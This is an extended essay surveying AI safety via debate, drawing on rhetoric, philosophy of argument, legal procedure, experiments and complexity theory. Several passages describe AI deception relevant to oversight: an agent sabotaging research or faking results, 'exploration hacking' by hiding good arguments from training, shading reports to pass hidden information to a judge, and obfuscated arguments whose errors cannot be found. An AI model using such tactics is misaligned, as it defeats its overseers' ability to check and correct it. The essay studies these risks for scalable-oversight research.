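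Even then, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding a competing party can leave a decision-maker worse off if disclosure is burdensome, because the parties may disclose less when they expect others to disclose more. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages. That is a strong assumption about AI debaters, given that the critic in Google DeepMind's early trials won by writing at length.

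### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what an AI developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. In their hypothetical setting, a company has an AI agent do AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing a week or two of human labour, and sends out a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

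1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The claim that good play leads to correct answers relies most on the view that truth has an advantage. To defend this claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous debate that follows up every possible argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge deciding each line. This debate would be too large to run, so the developer has to show that a short debate gives almost the same answers and that the enormous debate would usually be right.

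The short debate gives the same answers only if the debaters can find each other's errors, so obfuscated arguments must not be a winning strategy. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer protocol achieves this, but it also assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer. The enormous debate is itself right only if the judges are good enough. Their random mistakes should cancel out during training, but shared biases will not. A liar could also use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who each saw only one part would not notice.

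The developer also needs evidence that the agent uses its best arguments in training. An agent might deliberately avoid a good counterargument to keep it hidden from people, and training can't reinforce a move that the agent never makes. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule it out reliably, which they call a major gap.

The remaining assumptions are that the company keeps training the agent during deployment, so that the error rate doesn't rise, and uses it only where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. To give an invented example, if an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, the company should expect about ten errors and has to show that sabotage would take many more. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. Even so, they conclude that their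 argument is "not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a more general objection to safety cases of this kind. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but AI researchers have tended to write one to justify deploying an existing system.

The agent could also mislead people without giving a wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's paper might contain statements that are true but subtly misleading. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this possibility mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the protocol they study, one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that seems inaccurate. The judge tolerates small errors, so the first debater can shade many reports slightly in one direction and still win.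 The shading can convey information about a matter the judge never asked about, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits the shading but gives the judge more work. They measure the information available to the judge, which may be more than a human reader would notice.

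### Rhetoric is available to both sides

This view is compatible with judges being swayed by rhetoric. Aristotle complained that judges in court, who are deciding other people's affairs, tend to surrender to the litigants instead of judging between them. He thought that a speaker's apparent good character might be the most effective means of persuasion, and that there are people nobody can instruct. He compared moving a judge to anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He approved of the Athenian court of the Areopagus, which forbade speakers to talk about inessentials.

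Irving and colleagues also concede that people tend to judge an argument by whether it fits their prior beliefs. They expect the best debaters to try to influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They suggest using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to the better ones. They also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement, because a debate isn't working if every new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end. This check would not detect a judge who has settled on the wrong answer.

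*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the question of whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are. Those who think debate favours truth can reply that an honest debater can tell a vivid story or seem trustworthy just as well as a liar can, and also has the facts on her side. This reply works if persuasive skill helps both debaters equally. It may help the liar more, since a liar can choose whichever false story the judge will find most appealing, while an honest debater has to defend whatever is true.

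## The view that debate rewards the better persuader

People who distrust judged debate can accept that a false case has weaknesses a true one lacks, but they doubt that exposing those weaknesses is the easiest way to win.

### The orator and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias tells Socrates that his art is the ability to persuade judges, councils and assemblies. He claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, "you would find the physician was nowhere" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation). Gorgias sees nothing wrong with this power in itself. He says he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to take medicine or have surgery when his brother could not. He argues that if a pupil misuses rhetoric, we should blame the pupil and not the teacher, just as we wouldn't blame a boxing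 trainer whose pupil hit his own father.

Socrates then gets Gorgias to accept that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only before a crowd, which means before people who don't know about medicine. The orator doesn't need to know any medicine himself, as long as he has some device that makes him seem to such people to know more than the experts. Socrates also distinguishes persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces only belief. He thinks orators in court produce only belief, because nobody could teach so many people such important matters in a short time.

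Like Gorgias's contest, AI debate normally has an ignorant judge and a short hearing. But in his contest the orator has all the persuasive skill and the doctor has all the medical knowledge. In the design by Irving and colleagues, one model plays both sides, so the debaters are equal in skill and knowledge. Gorgias also teaches rhetoric, so he has a motive to exaggerate what it can do.

### Arguing to win

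The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, in *The Art of Controversy*, described eristic argument as the art of holding one's own in a dispute, whether one is right or wrong. He compared it to fencing, where the master doesn't consider who was right in the quarrel that led to the duel. He mostly blamed vanity for this way of arguing, but he also thought it can be sensible to keep defending a position that seems lost. Otherwise, we may give up a true position because an opponent has refuted our proof, and realise only later that there was another proof.

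One of Schopenhauer's 38 stratagems for winning an argument is to announce your conclusion in triumph, as if your opponent's answers had proved it, even though they failed to support it. He thought this could easily work for a speaker with a good voice and plenty of impudence if the opponent was shy or stupid.

Another tactic is to appeal to people's interests. If a landowner praises steam engines on farms, an opponent can tell him that steam will soon drive carriages too, and that his horses will lose their value. This also works on an audience. Once guild members suspect that a claim would harm their guild, they find the arguments for it weak, and usually believe they have decided on the merits.

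Schopenhauer recommended a third stratagem for scholars arguing in front of an untrained audience, which is to raise an objection that only an expert would know is wrong. In his example, a geologist says that when a mountain range formed, its granite was molten, at about 480° Fahrenheit, and the sea covered it. (Granite melts at a much higher temperature, but this doesn't affect the example.) His opponent objects that the sea would have boiled away at 212°, and the audience laughs. The objection is wrong because water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, so once about half of the sea had turned to steam, the pressure would have stopped the rest from boiling. But Schopenhauer thought that explaining this to people who knew no physics would take a treatise, which they would not sit through.

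### Why pressure to win favours persuasion

The modern argument starts from what debaters gain by winning, since a trophy, a lawyer's success fee and an AI system's training reward can all depend on the verdict. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating* describes tournament debating as a "constraint optimisation game", with the assigned side as one of the constraints. Similarly, an AI debater that is right still loses if the judge votes against it.

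The next premise is that verdicts depend on more than soundness. A judge may favour the longer speech, the more confident speaker, whoever spoke last, or the answer she already believed. How much prior belief and advocates' skill sway human judges is an empirical question. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), David Africa, who reports having won the world's biggest debating tournament, recalls that debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" and speak very fast because judges reward it. Based on a few experiments of his own, he says something similar seems to happen with AI debaters.

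These features can also be easier to produce than a sound case. Building a sound case means finding out what is true and then explaining it, and a debater can sound confident without doing either. A confident tone might also help in any debate, whereas facts about passport processing help only in debates about travel. This matters for AI training, where a model may argue about thousands of unrelated questions and could be rewarded for the same tone in every one.

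If all this is right, pressure to win leads debaters to put less effort into soundness, even when the judge is sensible. Suppose a debater has a 50% chance of winning and one hour left to prepare. Checking her sources again would raise her chance to 53%, and rehearsing a confident opening would raise it to 58%. She rehearses, even if the judge cares more about evidence than delivery, because she has already done most of the useful work on the evidence. With a judge who usually notices bluffing, checking her sources could help more, and she would do that instead. The argument therefore depends on how much each kind of effort improves a debater's chances with a particular judge.

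Tournaments offer some support for this view. In American policy debate, a school and college format in which teams of two argue about a proposed policy, many speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. Ethan Elasky, a former debater who now studies AI debate, writes in the same discussion that the formats under the most pressure have degenerated. Their only remaining rules are two sides, fixed speech times and a resolution announced in advance, and debaters often don't even argue about the resolution.

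These are insiders' recollections, and nobody in the discussion measured how often the worse case won. Elasky also warns against taking the comparison too far. A human speaker has to present a whole case in a speech, while the theoretical protocols for AI explore a few branches of an argument that may be too large to write out.

Better rules may reduce the problem. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes an AI protocol in which the critic learned to save its best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. Policy debate forbids new arguments in the last four speeches for this reason. Another remedy Elasky mentions is to let a debater give up some of its reward in exchange for another round. *The AI Debate Debate* plays down the worry that people can't judge arguments far above their level, and suggests that researchers try debate and adjust the rules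 until it works, or give up.

Adjusting the rules is a reasonable plan as long as researchers can tell when a verdict is wrong. They can do this for school mathematics, but on questions that nobody can check, they can't distinguish a judge who has been fooled from one who has learned something. Debaters can also respond to new rules with new tricks. Time limits stop debaters from winning by talking for longer, but they led speakers in policy debate to talk faster.

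### Hobbhahn's essay and the replies to it

In *The limits of AI safety via debate* (2022), the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn listed six assumptions that he thought AI debate relied on. He and his partner had won a debating tournament, the Tilbury House Cologne Open (Leicht, *Tübingen wins Tilbury House Cologne Open*, 2019), but the essay doesn't draw on his experience as a debater. Hobbhahn spent only about five hours writing it, and he called debate a promising approach.

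His main example is about a judge's background knowledge. Suppose you travel back to 1800 and have to convince a judge that you played the online video game Fortnite before you left, while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. You would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet to a judge who couldn't verify that any of them existed.

Hobbhahn also argued that some false claims are easier to explain than the truth. Saying that tariffs help a country's economy takes one sentence, but in his view showing why this is false requires some understanding of economics. Even very intelligent judges probably hold some wrong intuitive beliefs of this kind, so a debater who wants to win will choose the simple falsehood. To illustrate what a skilled debater can defend, he imagined a physics professor who knows you very well and could probably convince you of a claim in theoretical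 physics whether or not it was true.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to each point, and Hobbhahn added the replies to his essay. Shah argued that the person from 1800 doesn't need to understand how a computer works, because the opponent has to choose one claim to attack and the debate narrows until the judge only has to decide something simple, such as whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other. If the opponent loses on that point, they can't go back and attack another. If a debater offers a simple falsehood, the opponent can point to something false that follows from it. Shah also argued that the physics professor is persuasive partly because nobody is there to contradict him.

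Hobbhahn withdrew most of his criticisms but defended the one about deception for longer. He imagined a debate in which current physics was badly wrong and both debaters knew it. The honest debater would have to teach the judge a new theory, while the liar could argue from the physics she already believed. If the judge stopped listening early, the liar would win. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward deception in this case, but argued that with more time the honest debater could first point out inconsistencies in current physics and then introduce the new theory. This persuaded Hobbhahn that lies are easier to refute than he had thought. Both came to think their dispute depended on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim, though Hobbhahn still seemed less confident that even the best judges would always reach the rational answer.

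Shah's reply works well against the Fortnite example because the judge can test a balloon. A later commenter on the essay raised a harder case, in which the judge doesn't understand the terms of the argument. The judge may need concepts from advanced mathematics to see why an objection succeeds, and some of these take a long time to explain. The commenter hoped that the judge could often manage with one property of the concept instead of a full definition.

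### Do the tricks cancel out?

The main reply to the view that debate rewards the better persuader is that both sides can use the same tricks. If a confident tone helps each debater equally, the outcome depends on the difference between their arguments. Schopenhauer thought that people who were in the right also needed to know his stratagems, so that they could recognise them and often use them.

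This reply is correct for devices that help both answers equally, as long as the debaters are evenly matched in each debate and not just on average. In the earlier toy model, if one debater is three units more skilful and a coin toss decides who argues the true side, average accuracy is 55%, compared with 73% for equal debaters.

Even when tricks cancel out, the judge may learn less. Schopenhauer advised answering a superficial argument with an equally superficial one, because this is quicker than explaining what is wrong with it. Two debaters who both follow this advice use up time they could have spent on the question.

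Other devices help only one side. Both debaters can appeal to common sense, but if the judge already believes that tariffs create jobs, the appeal helps only the debater who argues that they do. Practice doesn't remove this advantage, because it comes from the judge's beliefs and not from either debater's skill. It favors the correct answer when the judge is already right, as she often will be on everyday matters. It does the most harm when the correct answer is surprising, which is when she particularly needs help.

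The freedom to invent a story can also favour the liar. Suppose an honest debater has three true arguments, a liar has nine false ones, and each of the twelve is equally likely to appeal most to the judge. If both debaters choose their most appealing argument, the honest debater's will be the more appealing only 25% of the time. This is a worst case, because it assumes that truth adds nothing to an argument's appeal and that the opponent's reply subtracts nothing. Making the liar commit early should help, as it did in the test with handwritten digits.

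Finally, answering a charge may take far more words than making it. Suppose each debater has 500 words, a false charge takes 20, and a convincing answer takes 200. The liar makes three charges in 60 words and has 440 left for his own case. The honest debater answers two and has 100 words left, too few to answer the third. If the judge treats that charge as conceded, the liar may win. Doubling the limit to 1,000 words doesn't help, because the honest debater can then answer five charges, but the liar can make six in 120 words, which is still 12% of his allowance.

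A debater faced with a list of short charges could respond with a list of her own, but the judge would then have two lists of unanswered charges and little idea which to believe. Schopenhauer wished that every trick had a short, obvious name, so that people could call it out at once. Such names would save words, but they would make false accusations just as short as true ones. One of his own stratagems is to accuse an opponent of begging the question when he may not be doing so.

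Short attacks can also help the honest side. Schopenhauer's example is the claim that all ruminants have horns, which anyone can refute by mentioning the camel. This makes it risky to defend a false answer that depends on a sweeping generalisation.

The liar has an advantage in the 500-word debate mostly because he can make several charges at once. If the rules let him pursue only one, as Irving and colleagues propose, the honest debater has more than enough words to answer it. Schopenhauer's geologist, for example, could have replied in 30 words: "Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure, as in a pressure cooker. The first steam would have weighed on the sea like a lid and kept the rest liquid." His opponent might then question whether steam is heavy enough, and they could calculate the answer. But the geologist needs a turn to reply and an audience that has seen a pressure cooker.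 On a subject where the judge has no such experience, the answer might take a treatise, and the honest debater would have to break it into steps that the judge could check.

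## The view that joint inquiry should replace the contest

Some philosophers think the main fault of debate is that each side has to defend its position whatever it learns. A rule that limits a liar to one charge at a time doesn't fix this, because he is still defending a falsehood. Only the judge is free to look for the answer, and the judge often knows the least. These philosophers would rather have the participants look for it together.

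### Moulton's case against the adversary method

Janice Moulton made the complaint about her own profession in *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (Moulton, 2003), an essay that dates from 1983. She attacked what she called the Adversary Paradigm, in which philosophers evaluate a claim by exposing it to the strongest opposition they can find, mostly counterexamples. They admit that the test is imperfect, because a critic may miss a flaw and a defender may miss a reply, but they think any milder test would favour the claim and so be less objective.

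Moulton objected mainly to this method's dominance. She thought that philosophers who use nothing else assume friendlier criticism must be weaker, and that they ignore reasoning that isn't aimed at an opponent, such as working something out for oneself. She had little against the method as one among several, although she doubted that hostility brings out anyone's best reasoning.

Moulton's main argument is that most claims belong to a larger system of ideas, while debate works best on an isolated point. Two people can only start a debate if they share some premises, so a critic who attacks the system one claim at a time has to accept most of it for the sake of argument. When the critic defeats one argument, the system's supporters repair it or find another for the same conclusion. Moulton thought it could be more effective to leave the individual points alone and set out a rival system with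 its own evidence. She also complained that vague theories escape refutation in debate, because their supporters offer a few examples, promise the details later, and put off every counterexample until then.

Her best illustration is a paper she admired, Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion*. Thomson granted her opponents that a fetus is a person, then asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist with a kidney disease, who will die if they disconnect him within nine months. Surely they may disconnect him, so it doesn't follow from the fetus being a person that abortion is wrong. Moulton thought that no argument could work better against these opponents. But it leaves out most of what a woman deciding about an abortion has to consider, such as what the birth would do to her other children and what kind of life the baby would have. A counterexample shows that one argument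 for a conclusion fails, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion is false or what to believe instead.

This is a problem for judged debate if the judge needs an answer and not just a winner. Bob can refute Alice's claim about passports without showing that Bali is the better holiday. Irving and colleagues have the agents follow a single line of argument, and the judge treats whoever loses it as wrong about the question. That is reasonable if Alice picked her strongest line, but she may not have.

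Moulton also pointed out that losing in public seldom changes anyone's mind, because the loser can blame her own performance. In her reading, Socrates tried to show people their mistakes using premises they already accepted, rather than to beat them. Her objection matters less here because only the judge has to change her mind in a judged debate.

### When taking sides helps

In *Inquiry*, Bailin and Battersby treat argumentation as an investigation into whether a doubtful view is acceptable. They see no need for proponents and opponents. Someone still has to offer reasons, raise objections and revise the position, but any participant can do any of these.

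Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*, reply that joint inquiry suits ideal arguers better than real ones. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the purpose of arguing is to improve everyone's understanding, and they think people should cooperate by default. But suppose a couple are arguing about who has to walk the dog on a cold, wet night. A fully cooperative arguer would remind her partner that he had chased a raccoon away from the garbage the night before, and so lose the argument. Stevens and Cohen doubt that she has to remind him.

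Advocates of joint inquiry also think that opposition can improve reasoning. They draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that human reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to assess their attempts to persuade us. We criticize other people's arguments more carefully than our own. A group whose members disagree can therefore outperform its members working alone, whereas a group that already agrees tends to find more and more reasons for what it believes. Disagreement only helps if people admit when they have lost an argument, which requires a common interest in the truth.

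Some institutions rely on people taking sides. A defence lawyer who decides that her client is guilty and starts helping the prosecution deprives him of the committed advocate a trial is supposed to provide. Even outside court, someone who stays neutral while the other person argues for one side lets that side take up most of the discussion. Stevens and Cohen would let the neutral person take the opposing side in proportion to the other person's partisanship. Daoust, in *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*, objects that neither side of the debate over adversarial argument has settled what ideal argument is or what counts as approximating it. This matters because more cooperation can make a trial worse, as it does when the lawyer helps the prosecution.

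Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, distinguish an adversarial *attitude*, which is arguing in order to win, from an adversarial *stance*, which is arguing for one side, whatever the motive. Raising an objection requires neither. Trudy Govier argued in 1999 that all argument is at least minimally adversarial, since to argue for a claim is to argue against anyone who doesn't accept it. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality* (2021), she found flaws in her own defence of this view. Stevens and Cohen think people need opponents who take the stance without much of the attitude, like a sparring partner who may hit hard but is on the boxer's side. They admit that such opponents are rare.

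This supports AI debate less than it seems to. A zero-sum reward trains debaters to try to win as well as to oppose each other, and Stevens and Cohen think an argument suffers when the wish to win outweighs the wish to get things right. Their case also rests on human psychology, and a language model may not cling to its first answer as people do. If it doesn't, it would need a different kind of opponent.

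### Judges who investigate for themselves

In an inquisitorial procedure, which is common in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation instead of leaving the evidence to the parties. This gives the search to somebody without a side to defend, but it isn't quite joint inquiry, because the accused still wants an acquittal.

Economists disagree about whether inquisitorial or adversarial procedures should work better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' superior information against an ideal inquisitor's neutrality and find that neither procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, while the inquisitorial court averages the evidence it samples.

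Suppose, for example, that a court has to estimate a loss that is really £50,000, and five honest valuers put it at £40,000, £42,000, £43,000, £45,000 and £60,000. If the parties present the lowest and highest figures and the court takes the midpoint, it gets exactly £50,000, while the average of all five is £46,000. Now suppose the figures are £48,000, £49,000, £50,000, £51,000 and £82,000. The midpoint is then £65,000 and the average £56,000, because one freak valuation distorts the estimate more when a party can pick it out.

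In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin favors the contest. In his model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. This is because an arbitrator who hears from the parties can place the burden of proof on whichever of them is more likely to have the evidence, and rule against that party if it produces none. An investigator who finds nothing learns less from that failure. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, Block and Parker (2000) examined Shin's prediction that the two systems will treat cases differently when no evidence is found.

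John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind ran the best-known experiments in the early 1970s. In one, people read about other cases that led them to expect a certain verdict, then judged an assault case. Their expectation influenced them less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. In another, law students played lawyers and paid for each fact they uncovered. When the early facts went against a client, a lawyer who represented only that client searched harder than one who worked for the court. The extra searching gave the weaker side a better hearing, but it could also make the evidence look more balanced than it was.

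In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010, first appeared in 2000), Block, Parker and colleagues compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures reveal a fact that one party would like to hide. The adversarial procedure revealed more when the opponent had some clue about the fact, while the inquisitorial procedure revealed more when only the party hiding it knew.

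Both sets of experiments used simple, artificial disputes, so they can't settle which system courts should use. But what the opponent knows probably matters in AI debate too. A contest suits two debaters who have read the same story. If a model is hiding a plan and its opponent has no hint of it, having an opponent may not help much.

### Advisers who can change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Yuyang Jiang, Chacha Chen and colleagues turned joint inquiry into a procedure for AI advisers. They borrowed from human mediation, where a third party helps people to settle a dispute themselves. It works like this:

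1. Two advisers answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. The experiment keeps only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each adviser reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
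4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five rounds.
5. A weaker judge reads their final positions and gives the answer.

The aim is to find the *crux*, the point that would settle the dispute. One of the questions was to identify the key intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The correct answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose 6, which is 3 + 3. The crux is whether 6 can be combined with the two sevens to make 24, which is impossible.

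In the debate on this question, GPT-4o had to defend the answer 6 for five rounds. By the fourth, it was conceding that its opponent's solution was valid and objecting to its use of fractions. The judge still picked 3/7, but two people working together would have stopped once one of them conceded.

The researchers used 620 questions from three sets of very hard multiple-choice problems, mostly at graduate level or beyond. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each adviser had to stick to its original answer. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

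| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but debate did no better than chance. The judge scored 49.2% with debate and would have scored 50% by tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers, since one adviser was always right. The judge scored only 19.6% alone, but the improvement with debate is not evidence that the arguments helped, because the judge alone had to choose from the full list of options and debate cut the list to two.

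Disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than the better adviser alone, but in practice people may not know which adviser is better. When the researchers reran the test on a subset of questions where each adviser was right about half the time, disagreement resolution won 11 of 12 comparisons. A simple average of those results is 58.8%, against 42.4% for debate. Following either adviser would have given about 50%, so the advisers gained something from reading each other's reasoning.

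### When agreement helps

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the judge's accuracy. If we leave out the rare cases in which the judge rejects both advisers' answers, it is:

accuracy = P(both advisers end up correct) + P(they still disagree) × q

Here q is the judge's accuracy on disputes that remain open. Suppose the judge can only guess, so q = 0.5. If the advisers agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and still disagree the other 30%, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 65%. If the first two percentages are swapped, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 35%.

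In a debate with fixed sides, the advisers never agree, so accuracy is q. If q is the same under both methods, disagreement resolution is more accurate whenever the share of agreements that are correct is higher than q. That share is 71% in the example with 65% accuracy and 29% in the one with 35%. With a better judge, at q = 0.8, disagreement resolution would be 74% accurate in the more favourable example, compared with 80% for fixed-side debate.

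The experiments roughly fit this. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points from disagreement resolution compared with debate, while stronger judges lost about three points. The researchers' proof that weak judges do better with disagreement resolution also assumes that an adviser's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, but the advisers usually reported high confidence even when they settled on a wrong answer.

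### Collaboration, or just permission to concede?

Disagreement resolution differs from debate in several ways. The advisers are told to compare their arguments fairly, they list their conflicts, and they can switch. Double consultancy, in which the advisers don't reply to each other, beat debate by 7.8 points. More than half of the 12.9-point gap between disagreement resolution and debate therefore disappears when the advisers stop replying to each other. That leaves 5.1 points for collaboration and permission to switch combined. Those points come entirely from GLM and Kimi, since with GPT-4o and Claude double consultancy was more accurate than disagreement resolution.

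A side experiment suggests that the collaborative instructions had little effect. On 126 science questions, Jiang and colleagues told one adviser either to seek quick agreement or to put truth ahead of agreement. Each instruction changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. I suspect most of the benefit comes from no longer forcing a model to defend a wrong answer. If so, a contest could keep much of that benefit. In the original game by Irving and colleagues, both agents may give the same answer, and in proposer-critic debate the critic can choose whether to attack. A direct test would let advisers switch sides while still rewarding them for persuading the judge, but this experiment didn't include one.

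Letting participants switch answers can also do harm. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, and 36% of its moves took it from the right answer to the wrong one. This readiness to switch is the opposite of the human stubbornness that Stevens and Cohen want opponents to use. A model that gives in this easily might do better if it had to defend its answer for a round or two before conceding.

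Joint inquiry may also leave the judge with little to do. The advisers reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, overruled them in only two of those. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on theirs, which makes it uncomfortably close to the hypothetical judge who believes whatever a single adviser says.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say both methods would be similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, yet they also call their own method, disagreement resolution, structurally safer than debate. I doubt it is safer against a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an honest opponent's objection stays on the record even if the judge ignores it, but in disagreement resolution, if a dishonest adviser persuades a pliable one like GPT-4o to switch, the judge is left with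 two experts who agree.

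## Can an honest debater always expose a false argument?

An honest debater can object to a false argument only after finding a flaw in it. Whether this is always possible is partly a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Its theorems about debate are exact, but they treat the judge as a simple computer program, and most assume that the program never makes a mistake.

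### From checking a proof to judging a debate

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a *polynomial-time* program, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. For a question 100 symbols long, the square is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices would take about 10^30 steps, too many for a computer to finish in practice.

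Without help, such a judge can answer only questions in the class P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time. It can do more with an adviser. Suppose someone has a list of 100 numbers and asks whether some of them add up to exactly 5,000. The judge can't try all 10^30 selections, but if an adviser names one, the judge can quickly add it up. The class NP consists of questions like this, where every true "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. The adviser needn't be honest, because a false proof fails the check. Irving and colleagues compare this to training an AI system on human ratings. But if no selection adds up to 5,000, there is no known type of short proof that can always show this.

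A second debater helps with harder questions. Alice makes a statement x about the question q, Bob replies with y, and the judge runs a check H that outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can be sure of winning if:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which contains all the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

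The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the best possible play by both sides gives the right answer. This is possible because the debaters can keep halving a long computation. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps before it starts repeating itself. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If she is wrong about the end, one of the halves contains a mistake, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

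### Three rounds to find a wrong sum

The same method works on a sum small enough to follow by hand. The numbers 4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 1, 8 and 6 add up to 42, but Alice claims they add up to 43. The judge is willing to add two figures at a time and look at one number on the list.

1. Alice says that the first four numbers make 22 and the last four make 21. Bob picks the last four, which really make 20.
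2. Alice says that 5 and 1 make 6, and that the last two numbers make 15. Bob picks the last two, which really make 14.
3. Alice says that the last two numbers are 8 and 7. Bob picks the 7.

The judge looks at the last number, sees a 6, and rules for Bob. If Alice had claimed 42 and given correct subtotals, Bob would have had no wrong subtotal to pick.

But Bob has to know which half contains the false subtotal. That is easy here because he can add up the numbers himself. The theorem guarantees that he will know for every problem in PSPACE by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

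### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The honest debater defended the correct answer, as their earlier *Writeup* explains, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them.

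The researchers found remedies for some of the dishonest tactics. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate has to explain what the statement meant. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can locate.

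A debater can use logic to build a false argument whose flaw is hard to locate. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks some statement A that neither of them can settle, and asserts both that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so Bob can't tell which without settling A. Alice can then defend each assertion in the same way, using another unsettled statement. After ten levels, she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

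Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden error. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks equally plausible to him. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. Repeatedly halving the argument to find the error doesn't help, because he has to guess which half contains it each time, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is also about 1 in 1,000. To have an even chance, he would need the judge to check 500 steps.

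If the judge sided with Bob whenever he said that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long, correct argument by saying so. Checking individual steps would rarely help the judge tell a correct argument from a flawed one, because almost every step in the flawed argument is also right.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can choose some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for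 primality.

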